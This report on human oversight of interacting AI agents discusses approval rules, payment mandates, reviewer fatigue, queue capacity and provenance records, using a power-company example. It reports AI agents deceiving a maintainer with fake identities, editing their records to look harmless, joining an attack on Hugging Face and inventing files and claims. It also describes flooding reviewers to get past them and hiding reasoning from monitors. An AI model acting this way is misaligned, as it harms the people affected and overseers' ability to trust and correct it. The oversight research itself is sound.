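The power company could require every forecast to include the expected demand, the time of the weather data and a range of uncertainty. If the range were missing, the bidding agents would have to wait and the software would alert a forecaster. But a form can only show that each value is present and in the right format, so a wrong forecast with a narrow range of uncertainty would still pass. The same field can also mean different things in different organisations. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples. The firms therefore have to agree on definitions as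 well as on the form.

### Sorting decisions by risk

Reid and colleagues suggest that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review those that are irreversible, severe, unfamiliar or directed outside the organisation, as well as those in which the agent has low confidence.

Decisions can become harder to reverse over time. If a power station takes three hours to start, a decision at 2 p.m. to leave it off is easy to reverse at first, but by 4 p.m. it is too late to have the station running for the evening peak at 6 p.m. The software should therefore check how long a decision would take to reverse and whether another firm has already acted on it.

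How much harm a decision could do depends on what the other agents are doing, so the rule for sending decisions to a person needs to consider the group's totals as well as the size of each request. Otherwise an agent can buy 300 MW in ten purchases of 30 MW without any of them going to a person. It might do this even without trying to avoid review, for example because small orders are cheaper.

A rule that checks for novelty can help spot conditions the agents haven't met before, such as demand outside the range of recent winters. In the running example, the rule would have to use actual temperatures and demand, because the bad forecast made a dangerous evening look normal. A rule that measured novelty from the forecast would have sent nothing to a person.

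An agent's stated confidence is weaker evidence because it is often inaccurate in language models. Low confidence is a good reason to ask a person, but high confidence shouldn't exempt an action from review.

Combining the criteria into an average score is also risky, because a routine action with a catastrophic and irreversible effect could score lower than an unfamiliar but harmless one. For catastrophic risk, it is safer to send a decision to a person if its effect could be severe or irreversible, regardless of the other criteria. The designer also has to choose which actions go ahead if nobody answers, such as an order to start an urgently needed power station.

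The division of decisions between people and software can change as evidence accumulates. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a scale of authority that runs from making recommendations, through reversible actions with approval, to direct action. Zhu and Cai would widen an agent's authority only with evidence that people or software can detect its failures and recover safely. For the power company, a long run of successful bids on calm days would not be enough, because it is little evidence of safe recovery on a cold evening.

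### Approval that travels with a payment

When an agent buys something from another firm, the seller needs to know whether a person authorised the purchase. One way to show this is with a signed mandate, a digital record of what the person agreed to. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the mandate's cryptographic signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, lets buyers authorise an agent's purchases through signed mandates in two ways. If the buyer is present, the agent assembles a basket and the buyer signs for the exact items and price. If the buyer will be absent, they sign instructions in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date, and the agent can buy when it finds an offer that meets them. The payment network and the bank can also receive a record showing that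 an agent was involved and whether the buyer was present.

For example, an engineer at the power company could sign an authorisation for an agent to buy a replacement pump for up to $10,000 within a week. The agent might find one at 3 a.m. and buy it while the engineer is asleep. The seller can check the signed terms without access to the company's internal systems, and both sides have evidence if they later disagree.

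Some commercial services already identify payments made by agents. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets some bank customers authorise an agent to complete purchases. The seller, the seller's bank and the card issuer can each recognise that an agent made the transaction.

A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the terms, but not that they understood them or that the agent chose well. It shows even less when the buyer is absent, because they have approved only a description, such as "a suitable replacement pump", and the agent could make an expensive mistake in deciding what fits it.

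People also change their minds. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who mistakenly sets an agent's spending limit at $20,000, then lowers it to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A signed mandate could fail in the same way if the seller checked the signature but not whether the buyer had withdrawn the mandate. Mandates that expire quickly reduce this risk but are awkward for agents that work for weeks. A final confirmation or a cooling-off period before the deal takes effect would give the buyer another chance to intervene.

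Mandates also approve purchases one at a time, so they have the same weakness as other approvals of single actions. If each of the company's 40 agents held a separate $10,000 mandate, together they could spend $400,000 without exceeding any single mandate. Across a market, thousands of customers might sign instructions to switch electricity supplier when a cheaper offer appears. One small price cut could then trigger thousands of validly signed switches at once, which might push up that supplier's price and send the agents on to the next one.

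## Matching the number of decisions to the people reviewing them

The power company's 40 agents send its staff 1,200 approval requests a day. If a careful review takes two minutes, reviewing them all takes 40 hours of work a day. A reviewer who spends six hours of each shift on requests can handle 180 of them, so the company needs seven reviewers.

An organization with only three reviewers may never notice that it has too few. They can still clear the queue by spending 54 seconds on each request, and every action will have a person's approval. The overload means they catch a smaller share of problems, but it doesn't create a backlog.

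### The permission-prompt study

By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code used to ask users to approve commands before it ran them. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these prompts with an automated check called "auto mode". *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment the company ran before the change.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

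Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

Anthropic also published data on ordinary use, in which users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't by itself show careless reviewing, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if 99 commands in 100 were safe. Users reject a much larger share of the plans Claude presents, 39%. Some probably just wanted a different plan, but they must have read Claude's to know that. Many users have also stopped reviewing commands at all, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

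The 13.6% figure might not apply to other settings. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a database was deleted. An engineer at a power company has more reason to be careful. But people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The command was also obviously dangerous, whereas an interaction failure can consist of requests that all look reasonable. Each tester dealt with only one agent, so the study didn't measure how people cope with forty.

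Fatigue alone may not explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking fastest from the start. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was defending a change to its product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation prompts make people careless. But he points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

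An independent experiment found a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked these overreaching actions 59.6% of the time.

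Several differences could explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Yan described each action in plain language, and the participants had only 18 decisions to make. Bad actions were also common, at seven out of 18. But even these participants took only about eight seconds per decision. At that speed, the power company's 1,200 requests would take less than three hours instead of 40.

### Why reviewers approve bad requests

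An agent asking for approval has already chosen an action, so the reviewer sees a recommendation before forming a view. This can lead to automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research showing that people are more likely to agree with a machine's decision when they see it first. Reviewers also use shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated passing test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct.

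Warnings don't necessarily stop reviewers from accepting harmful work. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their work. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code and said they had not dwelt on the alerts.

Fatigue is another reason. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping reviews when they were rushed. Agents can add to the load because they often look for another way to do what the user has just refused.

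There is some evidence of this strain outside programming. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies. Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to Fortune (2026). These results are self-reported, and the strain may come from demanding jobs that also involve checking more AI output.

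Bad requests are also rare, which makes them harder to catch. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. He had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more after the first half hour. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

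If one in 1,000 of the power company's requests is dangerous, each of its seven reviewers, reading about 171 requests a day, will see a dangerous one roughly every six working days. On most days, a reviewer could therefore approve every request without reading it, make no mistakes and finish early.

Over months, reviewers can also lose the skill they need. Mitchell and colleagues apply an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 about industrial automation. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operators get, but they still have to take over when something unusual happens. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarises related findings by Endsley and Kiris from 1995 that people who monitor a system notice failures later and need time to work out the system's state before they can intervene. This could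 lengthen the two minutes that the power company's supervisor needs to understand why imports are rising.

How fast people lose these skills when they oversee AI agents is less certain, since much of the evidence comes from early studies and personal accounts. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because judging a search result is easier than following a plan with many steps while an agent carries it out.

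Review can fail even when the reviewer is attentive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a proper decision. For example, a prompt to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Even a rested and conscientious reviewer can't judge that request without opening the script.

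### When more review makes a system less safe

If reviewers tire, sending them more requests can lower the number of dangerous actions they stop. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this with 125 coding actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Software gave each action a risk score and sent actions that scored above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a fixed number of requests. After that, its reliability fell by two percentage points with every request until it reached 20%.

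With a reviewer who could handle 25 requests before tiring, the best policy was for the software to send 64% of the actions for review. This let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the software sent everything. These results follow from a rate of decline that Turan assumed rather than measured in real people. Still, the simulation shows that the right amount of review depends on both the reviewer's stamina and the quality of the software's scores.

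An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success when the software sent most routine actions for review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions that Google DeepMind also expects attacks designed to wear reviewers out. In a multi-agent system, reviewers can be flooded even without an attacker, since a single wrong forecast could set off dozens of requests from agents that are all working as intended.

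### How many agents one person can supervise

Research on robots offers a formula for how many machines one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number "fan-out" in 2003. In its usual form, it is

N = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring that performance back to an acceptable level. While the person attends to one machine, the others can run by themselves.

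At the power company, 40 agents make 1,200 requests a day, so each agent asks for approval about once every 48 minutes. If the review takes two minutes, the agent works alone for the other 46. One person can then supervise 46/2 + 1 = 24 agents, so the company needs two people on duty at all times. This matches the earlier estimate, because 40 hours of reviewing spread over 24 hours is work for 1.7 people.

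The formula assumes that the machines are alike and don't affect each other. It also assumes that the person attends to each machine as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped the last assumption by adding a waiting time, WT:

N = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A machine may wait because the person is busy with another one, or because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help. An average wait of three minutes would reduce the number of agents each person at the power company can oversee from 24 to about ten, so the company would need four people on duty.

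Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with operators who each supervised four simulated drones. Including the time drones spent waiting for an operator lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67%, mainly because operators didn't notice when a drone needed them. The prediction still fell by 36% with a highly automated system in which people handled only exceptions. They treat even these reduced predictions as upper limits.

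Other researchers disagree about whether the original formula overestimates or underestimates the number of robots one person can manage. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue that estimates are often too high because neglect time mixes up how long a robot can safely work alone with how long a person believes it can. But *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found in simulations that the largest manageable team always matched or exceeded the formula's estimate. The result depended partly on how the system chose which robot the person should help next.

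For interaction failures, the most serious weakness is the assumption that the machines don't affect each other. On the cold evening in the running example, all 25 of the company's buying agents could ask to buy more power within the same minute. At two minutes per request, one person would need 50 minutes to review them all. The line overloads after 131 seconds, so the person would have time to review only one. If agents could revise their purchases only once a minute, the line would take 13 minutes to overload, and the person could review six.

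### Developers with several coding agents

The best recent evidence on people who supervise several AI agents comes from coding. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at their research organisation who regularly did this. Most ran two to four sessions at once, most commonly three. They sometimes failed to notice that an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and they lost track of which session was doing what.

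Long and colleagues then built a tool that helps developers divide up the work, records what each agent does and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers did similar sets of short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed 63% more tasks per minute and, at their busiest, ran an average of 3.3 agents at once, up from 2.3. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

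A dashboard can therefore help people keep more agents busy without making them better at correcting those agents. The experiment measured how much work people finished and how they felt about it, but it included no planted dangerous actions, so it can't show how often people would catch them. Three coding agents per person is far below the 24 from the formula, though coding agents may need much more attention than agents that submit routine electricity bids.

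Supervising more agents may also be more tiring. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that, in the survey by Bedard and colleagues, workers who used several AI tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk of mental fatigue.

### Why queues grow near full load

The power company could have software handle routine requests and send only 5% to its staff. They would receive 60 requests a day and could spend ten minutes on each instead of two. That is ten hours of work, which two reviewers could cover if each worked up to six hours. The company would rely on the software to catch anything dangerous among the other 1,140 actions.

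Two reviewers with 12 hours for ten hours of work can still fall behind, because requests arrive at irregular intervals and some take longer than others. Reviewers can't use a quiet half hour to do work that hasn't arrived yet. After a burst of requests, they need spare time to catch up, and a reviewer who is nearly always busy has very little.

For a single reviewer, a standard formula for the average wait is

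W = S × u/(1 − u)

where S is the average time per review and u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. It assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary widely. With ten-minute reviews, it gives these waits:

| Share of time busy | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 70% | 23 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes |

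Going from 90% to 95% adds only about half an hour of work to a ten-hour day, but it more than doubles the wait.

Two reviewers who share a queue do better than one. If all 60 requests arrive during the six hours when both are working, each reviewer is busy 83% of the time and the average wait is about 23 minutes. With a third reviewer, the wait falls to about two minutes. Each of the three is then idle almost half the time, which allows them to respond quickly but may look wasteful to a manager.

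Keeping some time free may also help reviewers perform better. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The seven reviewers who handle all 1,200 requests would be busy for 40 of their 42 hours, or 95%. The company would need ten reviewers to keep them below 70%.

Even these estimates are optimistic for an emergency, when quick answers matter most, because requests from interacting agents tend to arrive together. If half of the day's 60 requests arrived in one hour, those 30 requests would need five hours of review. Two reviewers would finish 12 in that hour and need another 90 minutes for the rest.

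Agents can shorten the queue by looking for answers themselves before they ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses the choice between searching and asking with a mathematical model in which several agents share one person, who can answer one question at a time. An agent that asks early can carry on with other parts of its task while it waits, but its question may delay another agent that needs the person more. Giving agents more work they can do without an answer can make them ask sooner, which puts more demand on the person. Giving each agent a larger job therefore won't necessarily reduce the number of questions a company's staff receive.

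Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum review load for each person. Above that limit, the system would have to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. They suggest tracking how long requests have been waiting, how much time reviewers spend on each one, and how often they overrule the agents. Time per request is especially important because reviewers can keep the queue short by rushing. If the average drops from ten minutes to three on a busy evening, the company has too few reviewers on duty, even if no requests are waiting.

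### Fewer prompts or better conditions for reviewers

Anthropic responds to careless approvals by asking people less often. In auto mode, Claude usually looks for a safer route when the check blocks a command. The system resumes asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI systems wears down the abilities overseers depend on, and that current products make this worse. They want developers and employers to redesign agents and jobs around overseers' needs.

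Some of the proposals change how reviewers make each decision. A reviewer could write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, which would make it harder to agree automatically. At high-stakes moments, the system could prompt the reviewer to say what evidence would change their mind. Other proposals concern the job itself. Reviewers would take breaks, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Employers would stop rewarding fast approvals and would not let anyone give an approval they benefit from.

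Anthropic has stronger evidence for a narrower claim. Its experiment directly compared an automated check with typical users, though only on single commands from one coding agent. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of research on people and automation but haven't tested their proposals together on people who oversee AI agents. They also acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that an employer could misuse data on how carefully each reviewer works.

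The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic concedes that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every command.

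How good a human reviewer can be is still in dispute. Anthropic compared its check with people clicking through prompts in the usual way, which is a fair comparison for most users of a coding tool. But a power company could train its reviewers, give each of them 30 requests a day, and let them rest. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor the research that Mitchell and colleagues review shows what catch rate such reviewers would achieve with AI agents.

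Yan's experiment gives one reason to doubt that fewer prompts are enough. For a second group of participants, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten for them to review, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the 59.6% blocked by people who reviewed all 18 actions. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The sessions were too short for much fatigue to build up, so fewer prompts might help more over a full shift.

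For the power company, the two approaches work best together, because the measures Mitchell and colleagues propose add time to each review. Suppose that writing down a judgement first adds three minutes. Reviewing all 1,200 requests would then take 60 more hours a day, which no company is likely to pay for. Reviewing 60 requests would take three more hours, for a total of 13, and three reviewers could do this while being busy about 72% of the time.

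Reviewers who see only difficult cases may gradually forget what a normal day looks like. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for people, which would give them practice and keep them involved. The power company could have each reviewer regularly prepare a demand forecast without the agents' help. That would take time away from reviewing, so the company would have to account for this when deciding how many people to hire.

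The software can also save reviewers time by grouping related requests, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Reviewing the 25 purchases of 45 MW from the earlier example one by one would take 50 minutes. If the software held them and presented them as one decision, a reviewer could spend ten minutes on the group and see that the line could not carry the total.

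## Giving reviewers evidence that does not come from the agents

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a group of requests can still approve harmful ones if the information on the screen is wrong. On the cold evening in the running example, a reviewer who compares the power company's bids and dispatch orders with the forecast will find no mistake, because everything on the screen comes from the agents and depends on the same bad forecast. To catch the error, the reviewer needs evidence from a source other than the agents, such as a thermometer reading or current meter readings of demand.

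### How a false picture forms

The reasons for one decision are often scattered across several agents' logs. A dispatch agent's log might record only that the company has sold little power for the evening and can leave a station off. A bidding agent's log might show that it sold little because of a forecast, and the reason for that forecast would be in a third agent's log. Reid and colleagues point out that a reviewer can struggle to piece together what the whole system did even if each log is clear.

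Agreement between agents can look like confirmation even when it adds no evidence. Suppose the company has three forecasting agents, each badly wrong on 5% of days. If their errors were independent, all three would be badly wrong on one day in 8,000. But if they share a weather feed that is badly wrong on 1% of days, they will all be badly wrong on at least one day in 100. Adding ten more agents that use the same feed would not bring the rate below one day in 100.

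Agents can also share errors without sharing data. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Elliot Kim and colleagues, which evaluated over 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two wrong answers would match by chance a third of the time. Discussion can make this worse, because developers train models to be agreeable and the models tend to move towards the majority's answer. A vote taken before the agents see each other's answers is therefore better evidence than one taken afterwards.

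Summaries also tend to keep conclusions and drop doubts. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes this in the AI Village experiment, where each agent keeps a memory file and condenses it when it gets too long. After a few rounds, the file may still record that the agent checked a document but omit the reasons to doubt the check.

In one Village project, agents offered charities a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded the rejection as a sign that the tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they told people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people. A manager who read only the agents' progress reports would have thought the project had a major partner. Errors in messages to people were common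 in the Village. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in which four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained errors or made-up information.

### The list of 93 contacts

The Village agents' four-day search for a nonexistent list of 93 contacts began with a similar invention. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, the organisers' account, reports that the agents were trying to gather 100 people to celebrate a story they had written. OpenAI's o3 made up a budget and a phone before it invented the list. When o3 told Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and named the empty file "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

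The name made the file look like the output of a real sign-up system, so its presence in the shared folder served as proof, and the belief could spread without anyone sending a message. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), a timeline of the project, o3 then added more apparent evidence by reporting hashes for files that weren't there. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, used to check that a file is the right one. Claude Opus then tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk. Sonnet did something similar and included three venues. By then, a reviewer who opened the "recovered" list would have found real addresses in it.

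Despite people's corrections, the search took more than eight hours of each agent's time. The organisers write that the agents gave up, while Reid and colleagues credit a person with ending the search. According to the timeline, users corrected the agents on day 63 of the experiment. On day 73 an organiser told them that a related belief about lost sign-ups was false, and that one of them had probably made it up before they all saved it to memory. But Claude wrote the timeline's summary, which carries a warning that it may be inaccurate.

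The corrections probably failed at first because people made them in a group chat open to visitors, some of whom were distracting the agents with requests such as emails about budgies. Meanwhile, the false claim was in the memory files that the software showed the agents at the start of every session, and the empty file was still in the folder. Kozobarich describes a similar incident in which agents spent a day looking for a document that did not exist and treated a human correction as gaslighting. The agents cited their logs, which were evidence only that they had searched.

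Deleting the file and correcting the memories might have worked sooner. Similarly, a supervisor at the power company who spots a bad forecast should replace it in the database and withdraw the bids based on it. Only telling the agents that the forecast is wrong would leave the wrong number in the database for the next agent to read.

### The code that a maintainer refused

In July 2026, agents being tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to deceive people who did not know a test was under way. The institute was measuring how well agents could attack a simulated computer network. It gave them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking to see the most they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single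 run.

In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project. It then used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes the project accepts, but the maintainer refused.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which draws on reporting by Reuters, describes how two accounts defended the change after a student named Sinan Can Demir warned the maintainer about the code. Demir didn't know that one agent was operating both accounts, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious.

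The two accounts came from a single source, although they looked like separate opinions. Running the code gave Demir evidence that didn't depend on what anyone had written about it. Claude's opinion was less independent than it might seem, since Mythos 5 is also a Claude model, but there is no sign that it misled him. He was also right to look early, because the agent edited its earlier activity to appear harmless when challenged. A later reviewer who read only the current version would have seen a cleaner record.

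The agents also affected each other across runs. One agent left public messages that offered to cooperate and explained how to reuse its accounts and other material. Later agents found and used them. A reviewer looking at a later run would have had to go back to an earlier one to learn where the accounts came from.

AISI noticed the activity three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The evaluation had no live monitoring of its own. The institute judged that some attempts had come close to succeeding and that "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" had stopped them. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the lack of monitoring the common failure in this and similar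 incidents at AI companies. By October the institute had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

We can't estimate from this incident how often agents would do this in ordinary use, because the filters were off and, in some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI also can't tell how much the agents' behaviour depended on a belief that they were still in a simulation. Nor can we estimate from one refusal how often maintainers would refuse, especially since this maintainer had a warning from a stranger who was willing to test the code himself.

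### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Stanislav Petrov had much less time, about ten minutes according to Russia Matters, to decide whether a report was false. He was the Soviet duty officer at a command centre near Moscow for Oko, a satellite system that detected missile launches. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) explains that the system was meant to give the Soviet Union a few extra minutes to decide how to react to a US attack. One night it reported the launch of a US nuclear missile, followed by four more. Petrov correctly reported a false alarm.

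According to Physics Today, Petrov doubted the alert mainly because he expected the United States to begin a nuclear war with a barrage of missiles to cripple the Soviet Union, and five were far too few. Ground-based radar also showed nothing unusual. He distrusted the satellites too, and he had good grounds to, since he spent most of his working time fine-tuning Oko's software.

The radar was valuable because it worked on a different principle from the satellites, but it was slower. It would have detected real missiles only some minutes after launch, so an empty radar screen was weak evidence at first and became stronger with every minute that passed. Petrov could use his argument from the number of missiles immediately, but it depended on a guess about American plans. In 1979, computers at several US military headquarters wrongly reported a massive Soviet attack. Petrov's reasoning would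 have supported that alarm, but radar and satellite data showed that it was false.

People retell Petrov's story because it ended well, so it is hard to generalise from. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that three weeks earlier the Soviet military had shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007. People made the decisions then too, and all 269 people on the airliner died. Anyone who considers only Petrov's case will overestimate how reliably people recognise a false picture under pressure.

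Several levels of command stood between Petrov and any decision to launch, and Soviet plans relied mainly on retaliating after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. The popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war therefore also goes too far. His judgement was still good and took courage, but the case gives no reason to rely on one alert person with no second source of information and nobody above them to catch a mistake.

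### Separate data sources

The power company can give its reviewers measured temperatures, metered demand and the flow on each line, sent directly from the instruments to their screens. If checking against a separate source revealed nine out of ten bad weather feeds, the forecasting agents would share an undetected error from the feed on one day in 1,000 instead of one in 100.

That estimate assumes the second source fails independently of the first. A second commercial forecast may not fail independently, because two weather companies can start from the same satellite observations. A buyer should therefore ask where a supplier gets its data before paying for its forecast as a cross-check. Measurements are more independent, but they describe present conditions. As with Petrov's radar, they may confirm a problem too late to start a power station that needs three hours' notice.

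False alarms are another drawback. Suppose software compares the forecast with measurements every 15 minutes and flags a harmless difference in 2% of comparisons, or about 700 times a year. If the feed is wrong on 1% of days, that is three or four real errors a year, so reviewers would see roughly 200 harmless alerts for every real one. The company could flag only larger differences, but then it would miss smaller errors or catch them later.

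When two sources disagree, the reviewer knows that something is wrong but not which source to believe. The designer should decide in advance what happens until the disagreement is resolved. The power company is usually safer planning for the higher estimate of demand, because running an unneeded power station only wastes fuel, while too little generation can contribute to a blackout. For Petrov, acting on a false alarm was the greater danger, so the safer default was to wait for confirmation.

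### Records of where information came from

A provenance record shows who or what created a piece of information, when, and from which sources. Reid and colleagues suggest attaching these records to shared files and distinguishing agent-generated files from verified ones. In the AI Village, a record would have shown that Sonnet created the contact list without any source after o3 asked for it.

Ordinary software has to write these records and keep them where agents can't change them, since an agent that invents a file can also invent a hash for it. The software also needs to keep old versions. At the power company, each forecast could include the name of the weather feed, the time of the data and any later changes.

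The main drawback is that every tool in the chain has to pass the record on. If a bidding agent copies a demand figure into an ordinary message, the figure's history is lost. Reid and colleagues also propose logging what each agent inferred from the information it received. In their travel-booking example, the log would show where the assumption about a business-class ticket came in. This logging also produces more data to store and search.

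Information can be false even when its origin is recorded perfectly. For example, a genuine weather company could send faulty data. A label such as "verified" is useful only if it includes who checked the file and what they checked it against. Otherwise, a file could be labeled "verified" just because one agent agreed with another. Records also tend not to extend beyond the company. If another firm's agent sends a figure, the power company can record which firm sent it but not how that firm arrived at it, unless the market's rules require firms to share this.

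### Maps of who told whom what

Software can combine the records into a map of how information moved between agents, which Reid and colleagues call a network interaction graph. It is most useful for finding out how many independent sources a group of requests has. If 25 buying agents ask for electricity and their requests are all based on one weather feed, the reviewer knows that checking the feed matters more than reading the requests.

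Maps grow quickly. If each decision draws on five pieces of information, and each of those draws on five more, a reviewer who goes back three steps has 125 sources to consider. The software therefore needs to highlight the sources that many branches share and hide most of the rest. It could hide something important, such as a warning that only one agent received.

A map built from messages alone would have missed much of the AI Village case, because the belief spread through the empty file without messages. The company could record every file that an agent opens, but this wouldn't prove that a file affected the agent's decision. The map also wouldn't show effects that pass through the outside world. When another firm's purchases push up the price and the company's agents respond, the map would show only that the agents read a price.

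### The agents' own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reviewers can read it. Reid and colleagues consider this text one of the best tools available for understanding an agent's decisions, although it doesn't always match what the model goes on to do. The text is much better evidence of why an agent did something than of whether the facts the agent relied on are true.

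Developers could also lose this source of evidence. Training that rewards only efficient results may push models towards reasoning that people can't read. If developers penalise agents in training for messages that a monitor finds suspicious, the agents may learn to hide what the monitor looks for. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the contents of messages and the monitors' scores out of training, which means giving up a convenient way to improve behaviour. They also suggest having software rephrase messages between agents to remove hidden signals, though this doesn't remove all of them and might lose a detail that the receiving agent needs.

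### Tools for searching logs

No reviewer can read everything that 40 agents write, so companies will use AI models to search and summarise the logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best account of how this can go wrong. It examines an incident in July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate with each other. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

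The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The investigation would have been impossible in that time without AI. But the analysis agents produced over a thousand pages that were also hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

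The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's account didn't make the deception clear. A second analysis agent, asked to check the first, suggested that the first agent's account might have made the behaviour sound too bad. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have caught a lie.

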